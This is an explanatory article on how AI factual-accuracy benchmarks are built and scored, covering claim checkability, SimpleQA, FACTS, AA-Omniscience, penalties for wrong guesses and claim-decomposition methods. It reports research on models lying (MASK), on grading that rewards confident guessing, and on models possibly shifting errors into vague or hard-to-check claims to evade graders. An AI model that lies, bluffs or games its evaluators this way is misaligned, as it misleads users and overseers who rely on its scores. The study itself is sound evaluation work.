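# Checkable and hard-to-check errors in tests of AI factual accuracy

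## What makes a factual error easy or hard to check

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they state is false. Researchers and developers use benchmarks to measure how often this happens. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. When the answers are long, researchers usually split each one into claims, which are single statements that a reader can judge true or false without the rest of the answer. A verifier, which may be a person, a search program or another language model, then checks every claim.

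False claims differ greatly in how much work it takes to expose them, so the difference between checkable and hard-to-check errors is one of degree. Anyone can expose an invented book title in seconds by searching a catalogue. A specialist may need an afternoon to refute a wrong account of why a policy failed, and a second specialist may reject the refutation. A checkable error is a false statement that a standard procedure can expose with little effort, usually because it names something people can look up. A hard-to-check error is a false or misleading statement that the usual procedure cannot settle, or can settle only with a lot of effort.

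### A sample answer

Suppose someone asks a model whether closing the main street to cars helped the shops in Ardenby, an invented town, and gets this reply:

> Ardenby closed Mill Street to cars on 3 May 2021. "Footfall after Closure" (Hartley and Osei, *Journal of Town Retail*, 2023) found that the street's shops took 12% more money in the following year. The mayor, Ruth Calder, called the closure "the best decision this council has made". Takings rose because people on foot stay longer than people who have parked. Most transport experts now agree that car-free streets help small shops. Closures like this one benefit town centres considerably.

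Suppose also that nine of the street's forty shops went out of business that year, and that the study counted only the shops that survived. The reply leaves this out. The estimates of checking effort below are rough and assume a person with a web connection and a library login.

| Part of the reply | What a checker needs | Cost | Would two checkers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date | A council notice or local newspaper | A minute or two | Almost always |
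| The cited study | A catalogue search to see whether it exists, and the full text to see whether it reports 12% | Seconds for the search, up to an hour for the reading | Yes on existence, usually on the figure |
| The mayor's words | A recording, transcript or press report | Minutes if a record turns up, open-ended if none does | Yes, given a record |
| Why takings rose | Sales before and after, and figures from similar streets that kept their cars | Days of an economist's time | Often not |
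| What most experts think | A survey of experts, or wide reading | Hours, or the price of a new survey | Only if they agree on who is an expert |
| "Considerable benefits" | A meaning for "considerable" | Almost nothing, since most checkers would set it aside | Perhaps not even on whether it is a claim |
| The missing bankruptcies | Separate knowledge of what happened on the street | The cost of researching the question afresh | Often not on whether the gap matters |

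Even the date is easy to check only because a public record exists. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts. Kalai could tell immediately that they were wrong because he knows his own birthday, but a stranger could not check the birthday of someone who had never published it.

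The quotation is also easier to confirm than to refute. One press report is enough to confirm it, but if no search finds it, the model may have invented it or Calder may have said it at a meeting that nobody recorded. Checkers tend to settle such cases by convention. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from model answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. They instructed annotators to mark a claim that an event had *not* happened as supported if none of the web pages in front of them mentioned the event.

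The causal explanation is hard to check for a different reason. Shops in many towns may have taken more money after May 2021 simply because pandemic restrictions ended, so the checker has to work out what shops on Mill Street would have taken if the cars had stayed, and no document contains that figure. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) follows earlier fact-checking work in putting correlation and causation in their own category, separate from quantities, laws, predictions and personal experience. The sentence about experts is hard to check partly because it doesn't specify which experts or what sort of help. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) labels statements "ambiguous" if they sound factual but lack something a checker would need.

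Tests of factual accuracy often exclude vague claims before checking begins. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, keeps a claim only if it is specific enough for independent verification. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes an extraction program that keeps "up to 600 rotations per second" from a sentence about a neutron star but cuts "mind blowing speeds". Niwa and colleagues similarly treat the claim that Japan spends a "large budget" on scholarships for foreign students as uncheckable until the sentence includes a figure of 22.2 billion yen. These rules are reasonable because nobody can fairly score a word like "considerable", but they also mean that a writer can lower the error count by replacing a wrong number with a vague adjective.

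Checkers do not always agree on what counts as verifiable. When annotators for *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking conversations, reviewed existing datasets, they reclassified 52 conversational turns as unverifiable. The label covered two rather different kinds of turn, with 34 containing unsupported or contradicted factual claims and 18 consisting mostly of opinion or expressions of doubt.

The omission is the oddest item in the table because the reply contains no sentence to check. Every statement in the reply could be true and still leave the reader with the wrong idea. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, treats this as a limit of those methods, because a claim can be logically sound and still mislead readers who infer more than it supports. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI scribes, programs that write up consultations between doctors and patients. A model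 proposed possible errors in the notes and a panel tried to verify them. The panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Some of the suspected errors were presumably not errors, and an earlier filter for importance may have favoured some kinds of error over others. Still, the order is what one would expect if a panel mainly confirms errors it can find on the page.

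### Three degrees of checkability

The items in the table fall roughly into three groups. The date, the existence of the study, and the mayor's words, if a newspaper printed them, can be checked against a reference source. This work is fast. People who annotated part of *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, processed about 350 claims an hour, or about one every ten seconds.

For others, the evidence exists but interpreting it takes expertise. An expert could judge whether the study's method supports the 12% figure and, with luck, what caused the rise. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied the long research reports that AI systems write from web searches, where verifying a single claim can take hours. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields, including hidden test claims whose correctness the researchers already knew. The specialists judged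 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so rejecting them all would have produced a higher score.

Some claims, including very precise ones, cannot be settled with the available evidence. Niwa and colleagues give the example of a claim that the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994. Unsettled claims are common. Of the 1,913 claims in their benchmark, annotators found support for 48.6% and evidence against 13.1%. They could not settle 29.2%, and the remaining 9.1% could not be checked at all because they were value judgements, hypotheticals and the like. Empty searches do not explain the unsettled share, since all but two claims came with at least one page to read. One careless annotator does not explain it either, because a single annotator's evidence outweighed two colleagues who had found none.

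A claim that annotators cannot settle may still be true. Of the claims these annotators could settle, 21% were wrong. The error rate among the unsettled claims may be higher, if models fabricate most where records are sparse, or lower, if many of those claims are true but too mundane for anyone to have recorded. Estimating that rate takes sampling and some arithmetic, and the result depends on the verifier as well as the model.

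How hard an error is to check also depends on the checker's time, budget and access to sources. The Japanese annotators had up to ten pages per claim, all from approved sites, with no PDFs or paywalled pages. Three people together spent about nine minutes on each claim, at a cost of roughly $7.50. A hospital register would presumably show the minute Ohtani was born, and a checker who could open PDFs would probably settle a fair number of the other unresolved claims.

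Better tools, like more money, make errors easier to check. Huang and colleagues had their specialists review the verdicts and evidence of successively stronger AI verifiers, and after three rounds the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. The breakdown of changed verdicts suggests that this gain came from the verifiers rather than from a second look at the claims, since specialists never corrected a wrong verdict when the AI verifier was wrong too. The verifiers varied widely in accuracy, even with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1. Older ones that compare a claim with snippets from search results judged at most 58.5% of the benchmark's claims correctly, while one that reads documents and asks follow-up questions reached 83.4%, at $1.16 a claim. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the price to 21 cents a claim and lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

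How hard a claim is to check can change. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grades false articles from 1, for something a checker can debunk within a minute, to 5, for several claims that need an expert and that even the expert may be unable to debunk. The paper's AI fact-checker cost about 18 US cents an article, cheap enough for an editor to check material that human staff would not have had time for. As such tools improve, errors become easier to check. The facts can change too, as they can for nearly half of the questions behind the Japanese benchmark, which is why every label in it carries a date.

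Checkers tend to agree less as the work gets harder. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators judged whether source articles supported a set of claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.68 when nobody reported being unsure and 0.38 when at least one person did. In the work on *MUCH*, most disagreements came from a neutral label, and the finished benchmark has only factual and non-factual labels. Using two labels makes the data tidier but forces a verdict on doubtful cases.

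### Hallucination and lying

People usually call a model's false statements hallucinations, and the word has two common senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the older sense to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. In work on summaries, it similarly meant a claim that the given document does not support, even if the claim is true. Later, as people began to ask models questions without supplying a document, the word came to mean a statement that contradicts the facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses it in this newer sense, for "confident, plausible falsehoods".

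The same answer can be an error in one sense and correct in another. Suppose a document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and a model asked where the document places them answers Paris. The answer is true of the world but a hallucination with respect to the document. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give this example in *HalluLens*. They use "hallucination" only for conflicts with the input or the training data, and "factuality" for agreement with the world. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, though by late 2024 the answer was out of date. Liu and colleagues prefer to keep one term and specify for every test what the answers are checked against, whether a document, a database or the world. They also want a third verdict besides true and false, "unknown", for claims that nobody can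 evaluate.

Lying is different from hallucination. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as stating what one believes to be false with the intent that the listener accept it. Whether a model has beliefs is disputed, but the paper treats as a belief the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. A lie in this sense can happen to be true, and a model can hallucinate while stating what it believes. If Hartley and Osei reported 2%, the 12% in the sample reply is unsupported by its source. If takings fell, it is contrary to the world. It is a lie only if the model would have given another figure when asked neutrally and meant the reader to believe this one. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. A test of factual accuracy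 measures hallucination, either against a source or against the world, while other tests measure lying.

### Judges, rewards and two questions

Because human checking is slow and expensive, many benchmarks use a language model as a judge, which reads an answer, sometimes alongside evidence, and returns a verdict or score. These judges also need to be checked. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that every judge tested agreed better with the reference verdicts on long factual answers when it could use a fact-checking tool.

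Scores also influence the models. In reinforcement learning, a person or program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Benchmark scores can influence a model even when they aren't used in training this way. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers in effect optimise for these scores throughout their work, including when they choose data and architectures.

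Tests may give checkable errors too much weight. The person who asked the question in the sample wanted to know whether the closure helped, but a plain count treats the date and the reason for the rise in takings as one claim each, drops the "considerable benefits" and misses the bankruptcies. The most important claims in an answer are not necessarily the hardest to check, though. In the Japanese benchmark, only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and annotators left 29% of those unsettled, against 28% of the supplementary ones. The six models that Niwa and colleagues tried as verifiers did do worse on the direct answers, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them.

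The other question is whether training on such tests changes the kinds of false claims a model makes. A model that loses points for wrong dates might learn the right ones. It might also learn to write vague phrases like "in recent years" instead, or to write more about causes and consensus, where a verifier seldom catches errors. Displacement here means a rise in hard-to-check errors caused this way. Or training that makes dates more accurate might also make explanations more accurate.

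## How benchmarks choose questions and grade short answers

Only some statements in the reply about Ardenby would make good benchmark questions. "On what date did Ardenby close Mill Street to cars?" would work because it has one short answer that will never change, but "Did the closure help the shops?" has no answer that everyone would accept. A designer could instead ask what rise in takings Hartley and Osei reported. A model that answered "12%" would then get full marks, even though the study ignored the shops that had closed.

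Most well-known tests of factual accuracy rely on questions with short, settled answers, and their designers go to some trouble to find them.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released SimpleQA in 2024. It contains 4,326 short questions written by AI trainers, people who write and label data for the company. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules the trainers had to follow. Each question needed a single, indisputable answer. Trainers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so they had to ask for the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. Trainers had to link to a web page that supported the answer. A second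 trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites.

These rules exclude opinions, forecasts, facts on which the records conflict, and nearly every question that begins with "why". Dates, people, numbers and places make up 82% of SimpleQA's answers. A third trainer's answers to 1,000 of the finished questions suggested that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. One common fault was that reputable sources disagreed, as two websites did about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. SimpleQA counts such a conflict as an error in the data, whereas a historian would take it as a reason to look further.

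The questions also had to be difficult, so trainers checked four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Since the correct answer had to be short and indisputable, the difficulty had to come mainly from obscurity. One question is about which American television station a Canadian reality series first appeared on. A model will struggle to recall that, but anyone with the reference answer can grade the reply quickly.

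A language model does the marking, with three possible grades:

- *Correct* means that the reply contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it.
- *Incorrect* means that the reply contradicts the reference answer in any way, even tentatively.
- *Not attempted* means that the reply leaves out some or all of the reference answer without contradicting it.

One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. By these definitions, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, while "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect. A reply that named Weghorst but gave a false account of how the goal came about would still be correct, because the grader compares only the name.

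Researchers at Google later found wrong labels, repeated questions and an uneven spread of topics in SimpleQA. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 cleaner questions. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, shows that developers still use this version.

### HalluLens, FACTS and AA-Omniscience

Once a fixed set of questions is on the web, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. Bang and colleagues designed HalluLens to avoid this by having a program write new questions for every run. Two of its three new tasks, one with short answers and one with long passages, draw on Wikipedia, which the researchers assume most advanced models have seen in training. Neither task can test facts that Wikipedia lacks. Under the HalluLens definition, a model that repeats a mistake from Wikipedia has not hallucinated.

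The third task consists of questions about things that do not exist, to which the model should respond that it has no information. In one of the paper's examples, a model praises the novels sold at an invented Hong Kong bookshop. SimpleQA could not include a question about that shop, because every SimpleQA question has an answer.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its partners released the FACTS Leaderboard in December 2025. The final score is the average of the scores on four tests (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, *The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025).

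FACTS Parametric is the closest to SimpleQA. Its 2,104 questions reflect what people search for, but each answer has to appear in Wikipedia and be a short name, number or term. It excludes yes-or-no questions because a model could guess the answer. Annotators marked an answer as inaccurate if they found no support for it online or if sources disagreed about it, and the researchers discarded the question unless a simple correction could fix it. They also kept only questions that five other models had all answered wrongly.

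FACTS Search gives models a search engine and asks for facts that take several steps to find. One question asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years (5,821). Three people had to agree that each answer was correct, unique, and unlikely to change in the next five years. A model has to combine sources to answer the boxer question, but it doesn't have to decide which source to believe or what the facts mean.

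The other two tests allow longer answers. In FACTS Multimodal, annotators list the essential facts about a picture, and a reply must cover them without contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge. In FACTS Grounding, a model summarises or answers questions about a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and AI judges check whether the document supports the reply. Replies can therefore include explanations, but only those the document contains, and a model passes even if it repeats a wrong cause that the document gives for an event.

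*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests specialist knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, used a program to write questions hard enough that only an expert should know the answers. The program also rewrote or removed ambiguous questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had too many answers, so the program changed it to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a given price. The benchmark can test whether a model knows a case's name, but a lawyer's clients mostly pay for advice on whether the case applies to them, and that advice rarely has a short, exact answer.

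### Why designers accept these limits

Wei and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, writing that they "sidestep the open-endedness of language models" because this makes factual accuracy much easier to measure. They checked 300 of SimpleQA's automatic grades by hand and disagreed with two. Anyone can rerun the test quickly and cheaply, and developers have little basis for disputing the results.

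Grading gets worse as answers get longer. For FACTS Multimodal, Cheng and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human annotators. The judge flagged 78% of the replies in which the annotators had found a contradiction, and more than a third of its flags were false alarms. If two models differ by a few points on such a test, some of the gap may come from the judge's errors.

The drawback of short-answer tests is that they contain no explanation or judgement and very little synthesis. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, written for journalists, notes that even the FACTS Leaderboard omits rapidly changing information and more complex reasoning, which make up much of a newsroom's work.

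This would matter less if models that recall dates well also explained things well. Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones, and later evidence suggests that it does so only partly. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions, once alone and once as part of a larger request. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where in the answer a fact appeared, and errors tended to follow other errors. These facts were all checkable, so accuracy on short answers could carry over even less to explanations.

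The FACTS results show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Parametric (76.4% versus 63.2%) and Search (83.8% versus 63.9%). It was less accurate on Grounding (69.0% versus 74.2%), and the drop was larger than the margins of error would explain. One pair of models is weak evidence, but someone who saw only the short-answer scores would have expected improvement on every part of the benchmark.

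### High scores and low error rates

At least for models that can search the web, SimpleQA is close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score too high for a benchmark to separate them. In 2025 GPT-5-thinking, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scored 95.1% with web search. If about 3% of the questions are faulty, only about two percentage points are left to gain. The construction rules made this likely, because trainers had to find web pages containing each answer, and a model with a search tool only has to find them again. In the same year, the GPT-5 family reached a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, a set of open-ended prompts that call for long answers.

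Recall without search has improved too, though it has more room to improve. In September 2025, the best model on SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F-score of 55.6. The F-score is an average (the harmonic mean) of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was answering 70.2% of the questions correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's own report on how it tested the model.

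Designers can also keep a benchmark difficult by removing questions that have become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, does this, and most models score lower on it for that reason alone. Leaked questions do not seem to be a problem so far, since models do almost equally well on the published and secret questions.

OpenAI now also tests models on ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how often the new model made any error in these conversations and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. Users can report a bad explanation as easily as a wrong date, so this method can find errors that SimpleQA cannot. It still depends on a user noticing the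 error, and people are presumably better at noticing a wrong date than a plausible but false cause.

Error rates from such collections are much higher than those from ordinary conversations. Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect on prompts resembling everyday use, and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a long response gives a model many chances to go wrong. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that GPT-6.1 Terra cut the factual error rate on OpenAI's internal benchmarks from 53.6% to 16.7%. OpenAI chose the cases in the Astra card because earlier models had failed on them, and it warns readers not to take the resulting rates as those of normal use, so the gap between 0.8% and 16.7% does not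 mean that the newer model is twenty times less accurate.

"Hallucination rate" has a confusing meaning in AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. In June 2026 the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5. This means that when GPT-5.5 did not get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know, not that 86% of its answers were false. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, misinterprets the measure by writing that Google's model hallucinates 4.2% on factual questions. Artificial Analysis lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for a sibling model, Gemini 4 Argon, and both are shares of the questions not answered correctly.

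A low error rate on a short-answer test is good evidence that a model can recall or look up recorded facts, or that it declines to answer when it can't. Declining may account for much of the low rate. On questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest error rate of the models Anthropic compared, at 12.1%, but it answered "unsure" to 55.2% of the questions and got about a third right. A high average also doesn't guarantee that a model will get an easy question right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models can do this, on which the best model scored 92.4% in December 2026.

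### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Whether a model guesses when it is unsure depends partly on how tests score "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is unsure should always guess. If two models know the same facts, but one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher and also tell its users more falsehoods.

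"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, most of them tests of reasoning, mathematics or coding, and finds that nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". It concludes that adding more hallucination tests will not help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. It proposes subtracting points for wrong answers on the existing tests and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can decide when to answer.

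Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and declining scores 0. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score of a guess is *p* − (1 − *p*)*k*. When *p* is 30% and there is no penalty, a guess scores 0.3 points on average. With a one-point penalty, the average is 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, so the model does better to decline.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence | Guessing pays above |
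|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

Guessing raises the expected score only above a confidence of *t* if the penalty for a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*). The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A very small penalty does not discourage low-confidence guesses, since a guess at 30% confidence still raises the expected score if the penalty is less than about 0.43 points.

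SimpleQA's F-score discourages some guesses, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it has a loophole. Under its formula, a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current score. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would therefore have raised the expected score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified, but not that of Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 77.0 on FACTS Parametric.

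The scoring rule can determine which of two models ranks higher. On the FACTS Leaderboard, where the main score is plain accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 30.6% of the Parametric questions correctly and GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly. But GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the questions and was wrong on about 16%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on about 64%.

AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for every wrong answer and instructs models to answer only if they are confident. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on it, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 compared with Fable's 46. Those figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly and Carbon about 5%. Carbon is probably the better choice for users who don't check any answers, though those who check every answer might prefer Fable.

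At least one general leaderboard has moved toward what Kalai and colleagues recommend. According to Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score for overall ability, gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of misses that were *not* hallucinations a weight of 5%. If both enter as plain percentages, a guess at 30% confidence always lowers the expected total, because even in the most favourable case the model must be more than one-third sure for guessing to raise it. Other parts of the index still don't penalise wrong guesses in this way.

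A penalty can prevent only errors about which the model is at least somewhat uncertain. Wei and colleagues found evidence of such uncertainty when they asked models the same question 100 times, since the answers the models gave most consistently were more often right. But the models consistently overstated their confidence when asked for it. A model that is 90% confident will answer even when a mistake loses three points, and if it is right only 60% of the time, it will lose points on average. Further training could correct this overconfidence. It is less clear that a penalty would help with a popular misconception that appeared so often in the training data that the model is not uncertain about it.

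The penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the grader noticing the error. A vague reply usually avoids the penalty. If the right answer is 30 September, "sometime in autumn" counts as not attempted in SimpleQA and is not penalized, which is fair because the reply is true. But a false reason for the rise in takings on Mill Street would also go unpenalized, because no question in these tests requires a reason.

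## How a long answer is split into claims

Unlike a SimpleQA question, a page of prose has no single reference answer, so its score depends on the claims taken from it. The page is split into claims before any checking, a step called claim decomposition, and an error left out of the claims cannot lower the score.

The process usually has four steps, though many programs merge some of them. A language model breaks each sentence into atomic statements, which contain one piece of information each. It rewrites every statement so that a reader can understand it alone, for example by replacing "the closure" with "the closure of Mill Street in Ardenby to cars". It drops statements that are irrelevant to the question or that no evidence could confirm or refute, and then a program counts the rest. The reply about Ardenby might come out like this:

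| Sentence in the reply | Claims | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Ardenby closed Mill Street to cars; the closure took place on 3 May 2021 | 2 |
| The study | Hartley and Osei wrote "Footfall after Closure"; the *Journal of Town Retail* published it; it came out in 2023; it reports that Mill Street's shops took 12% more money in the year after the closure | 4 |
| The mayor | Ruth Calder is the mayor of Ardenby; Calder called the closure of Mill Street "the best decision this council has made" | 2 |
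| The reason | Takings on Mill Street rose after the closure; people on foot stay longer than people who have parked; the first happened *because* of the second | 2 or 3 |
| The experts | Most transport experts agree that car-free streets help small shops | 0 or 1 |
| "Considerable benefits" | None, because "considerably" has no agreed meaning | 0 |

A strict program drops the statement about experts as too vague and loses the reason by leaving out the word "because", so it ends up with ten claims. A more inclusive program keeps both and ends up with twelve. If those two claims are false and the other ten are true, the same reply scores 100% with the strict program and 83% with the inclusive one.

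### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established this way of scoring long answers in *FActScore*. They thought whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because an average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of the atomic facts (single pieces of information) in each biography, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then labelled each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The score is the percentage of facts that are supported, and ChatGPT's was 58%.

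Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements. For their score, they assumed that nobody would dispute whether Wikipedia supports a fact and that all facts matter equally. Some later methods instead weight facts by importance. Min and colleagues advise against using the score on nuanced or debatable material and doubt that it suits human writing that deceives by implication.

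Annotators were supposed to set irrelevant facts aside without checking them, but the published scores still include them in the total. PerplexityAI, which searches the web and often copied material unrelated to the person, scored 71.5%. Leaving out the irrelevant facts would have raised its score to about 85%.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024 and covered many more subjects. It uses a model to extract claims with FActScore's instructions, rewrite each claim to replace vague references, and then decide whether the claim is relevant enough to check. The rewriting is necessary because SAFE checks claims with Google Search instead of a single Wikipedia article. FActScore could leave "His notable film credits include The Game" unchanged because the checker already had the right actor's page, but a web search needs the actor's name.

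The last stage proved unreliable. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) ran SAFE on five texts. It removed 11% of the 211 claims as irrelevant, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. When someone asked about beautifully decorated castles, SAFE discarded the construction dates of the Italian castle that the answer recommended. It also kept trivial statements such as "3.2 is a number". It split a description of Longwood House, a museum about Napoleon, into four overlapping claims, starting with the claim that Longwood House is a place. Overlaps like these cause one sentence to be counted several times in the final score.

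Song and colleagues instead propose VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims. They define a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. Along with each sentence, the model receives the question, up to three preceding sentences and the following one, so it can fill in names during extraction rather than in a separate rewriting stage. It is instructed to ignore advice, fiction and opinion. As one would hope, the number of claims per sentence ranged from 0.03 in short stories to 2.31 in passages continuing non-fiction books.

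Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. This result is less impressive than it looks because Song and colleagues had asked the raters to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce.

Newer extraction programs often select claims by similar criteria. *Nomad* (2026), which describes a report-writing system, instructs its extractor to look for numbers, dates, names and events and to skip "opinions, general statements, or vague assertions". *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) takes at most ten claims from an answer, so at least two of the twelve in the Ardenby reply would go unchecked. It also instructs the extractor to copy implausible statements exactly. Otherwise the extractor might correct a wrong date while rewriting a claim, and the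 verifier would then approve the corrected claim and miss the error in the answer.

### Lost conditions and causes

Splitting works well on text that mostly lists facts. Two researchers reviewed 410 claims for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) and found only one that misrepresented the original answer and 13 that a reader could not understand out of context. The answers were biographies and descriptions of topics in science and geography.

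Explanations are harder to split. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence stating that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm that he won and that he has the reputation without learning whether the victory contributed to it. Keeping the sentence whole preserves the link, but then the checker needs a source that makes the same connection, and search results often don't include one.

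*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often SAFE loses such information. Four annotators reviewed 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 real user questions, and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition. For instance, one answer said the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim predicted the fall without the condition. Another 38% of the incomplete claims contained an ambiguous reference, and 6% left out one side of a comparison.

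The annotators also looked for relations of time, cause or condition that none of the claims included, and found an average of 1.24 per answer, compared with an average of 24.5 claims that SAFE extracted per answer. Even one missing relation can matter, because an answer may contain only one or two explanations, and those are what someone who asked a "why" question most needs.

VeriFact adds a repair stage to SAFE. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing relations. If any of them flags a problem, a model restores the missing context or writes a new claim for the missing relation. This reduced missing relations from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer in a second set of answers, and 22.5% of claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% for SAFE. The gain may be smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers had picked answers in which SAFE's extraction often went wrong. GPT-4o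 was also one of the three models and judged the results.

When annotators added the missing context to incomplete claims by hand, the verifier gave 24.9% of those claims a different label. Far fewer were labeled as supported, and many more as contradicted. Scores based on incomplete claims are therefore probably too high, at least for answers with many conditions and comparisons.

Missing context affects other methods too. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson of Microsoft compared the verdict on each extracted claim with the verdict on a version with all its context restored. The verdicts differed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine. A claim can also receive the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a page about a John Miller who designs buildings could easily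 support the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", even if the original sentence was about Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

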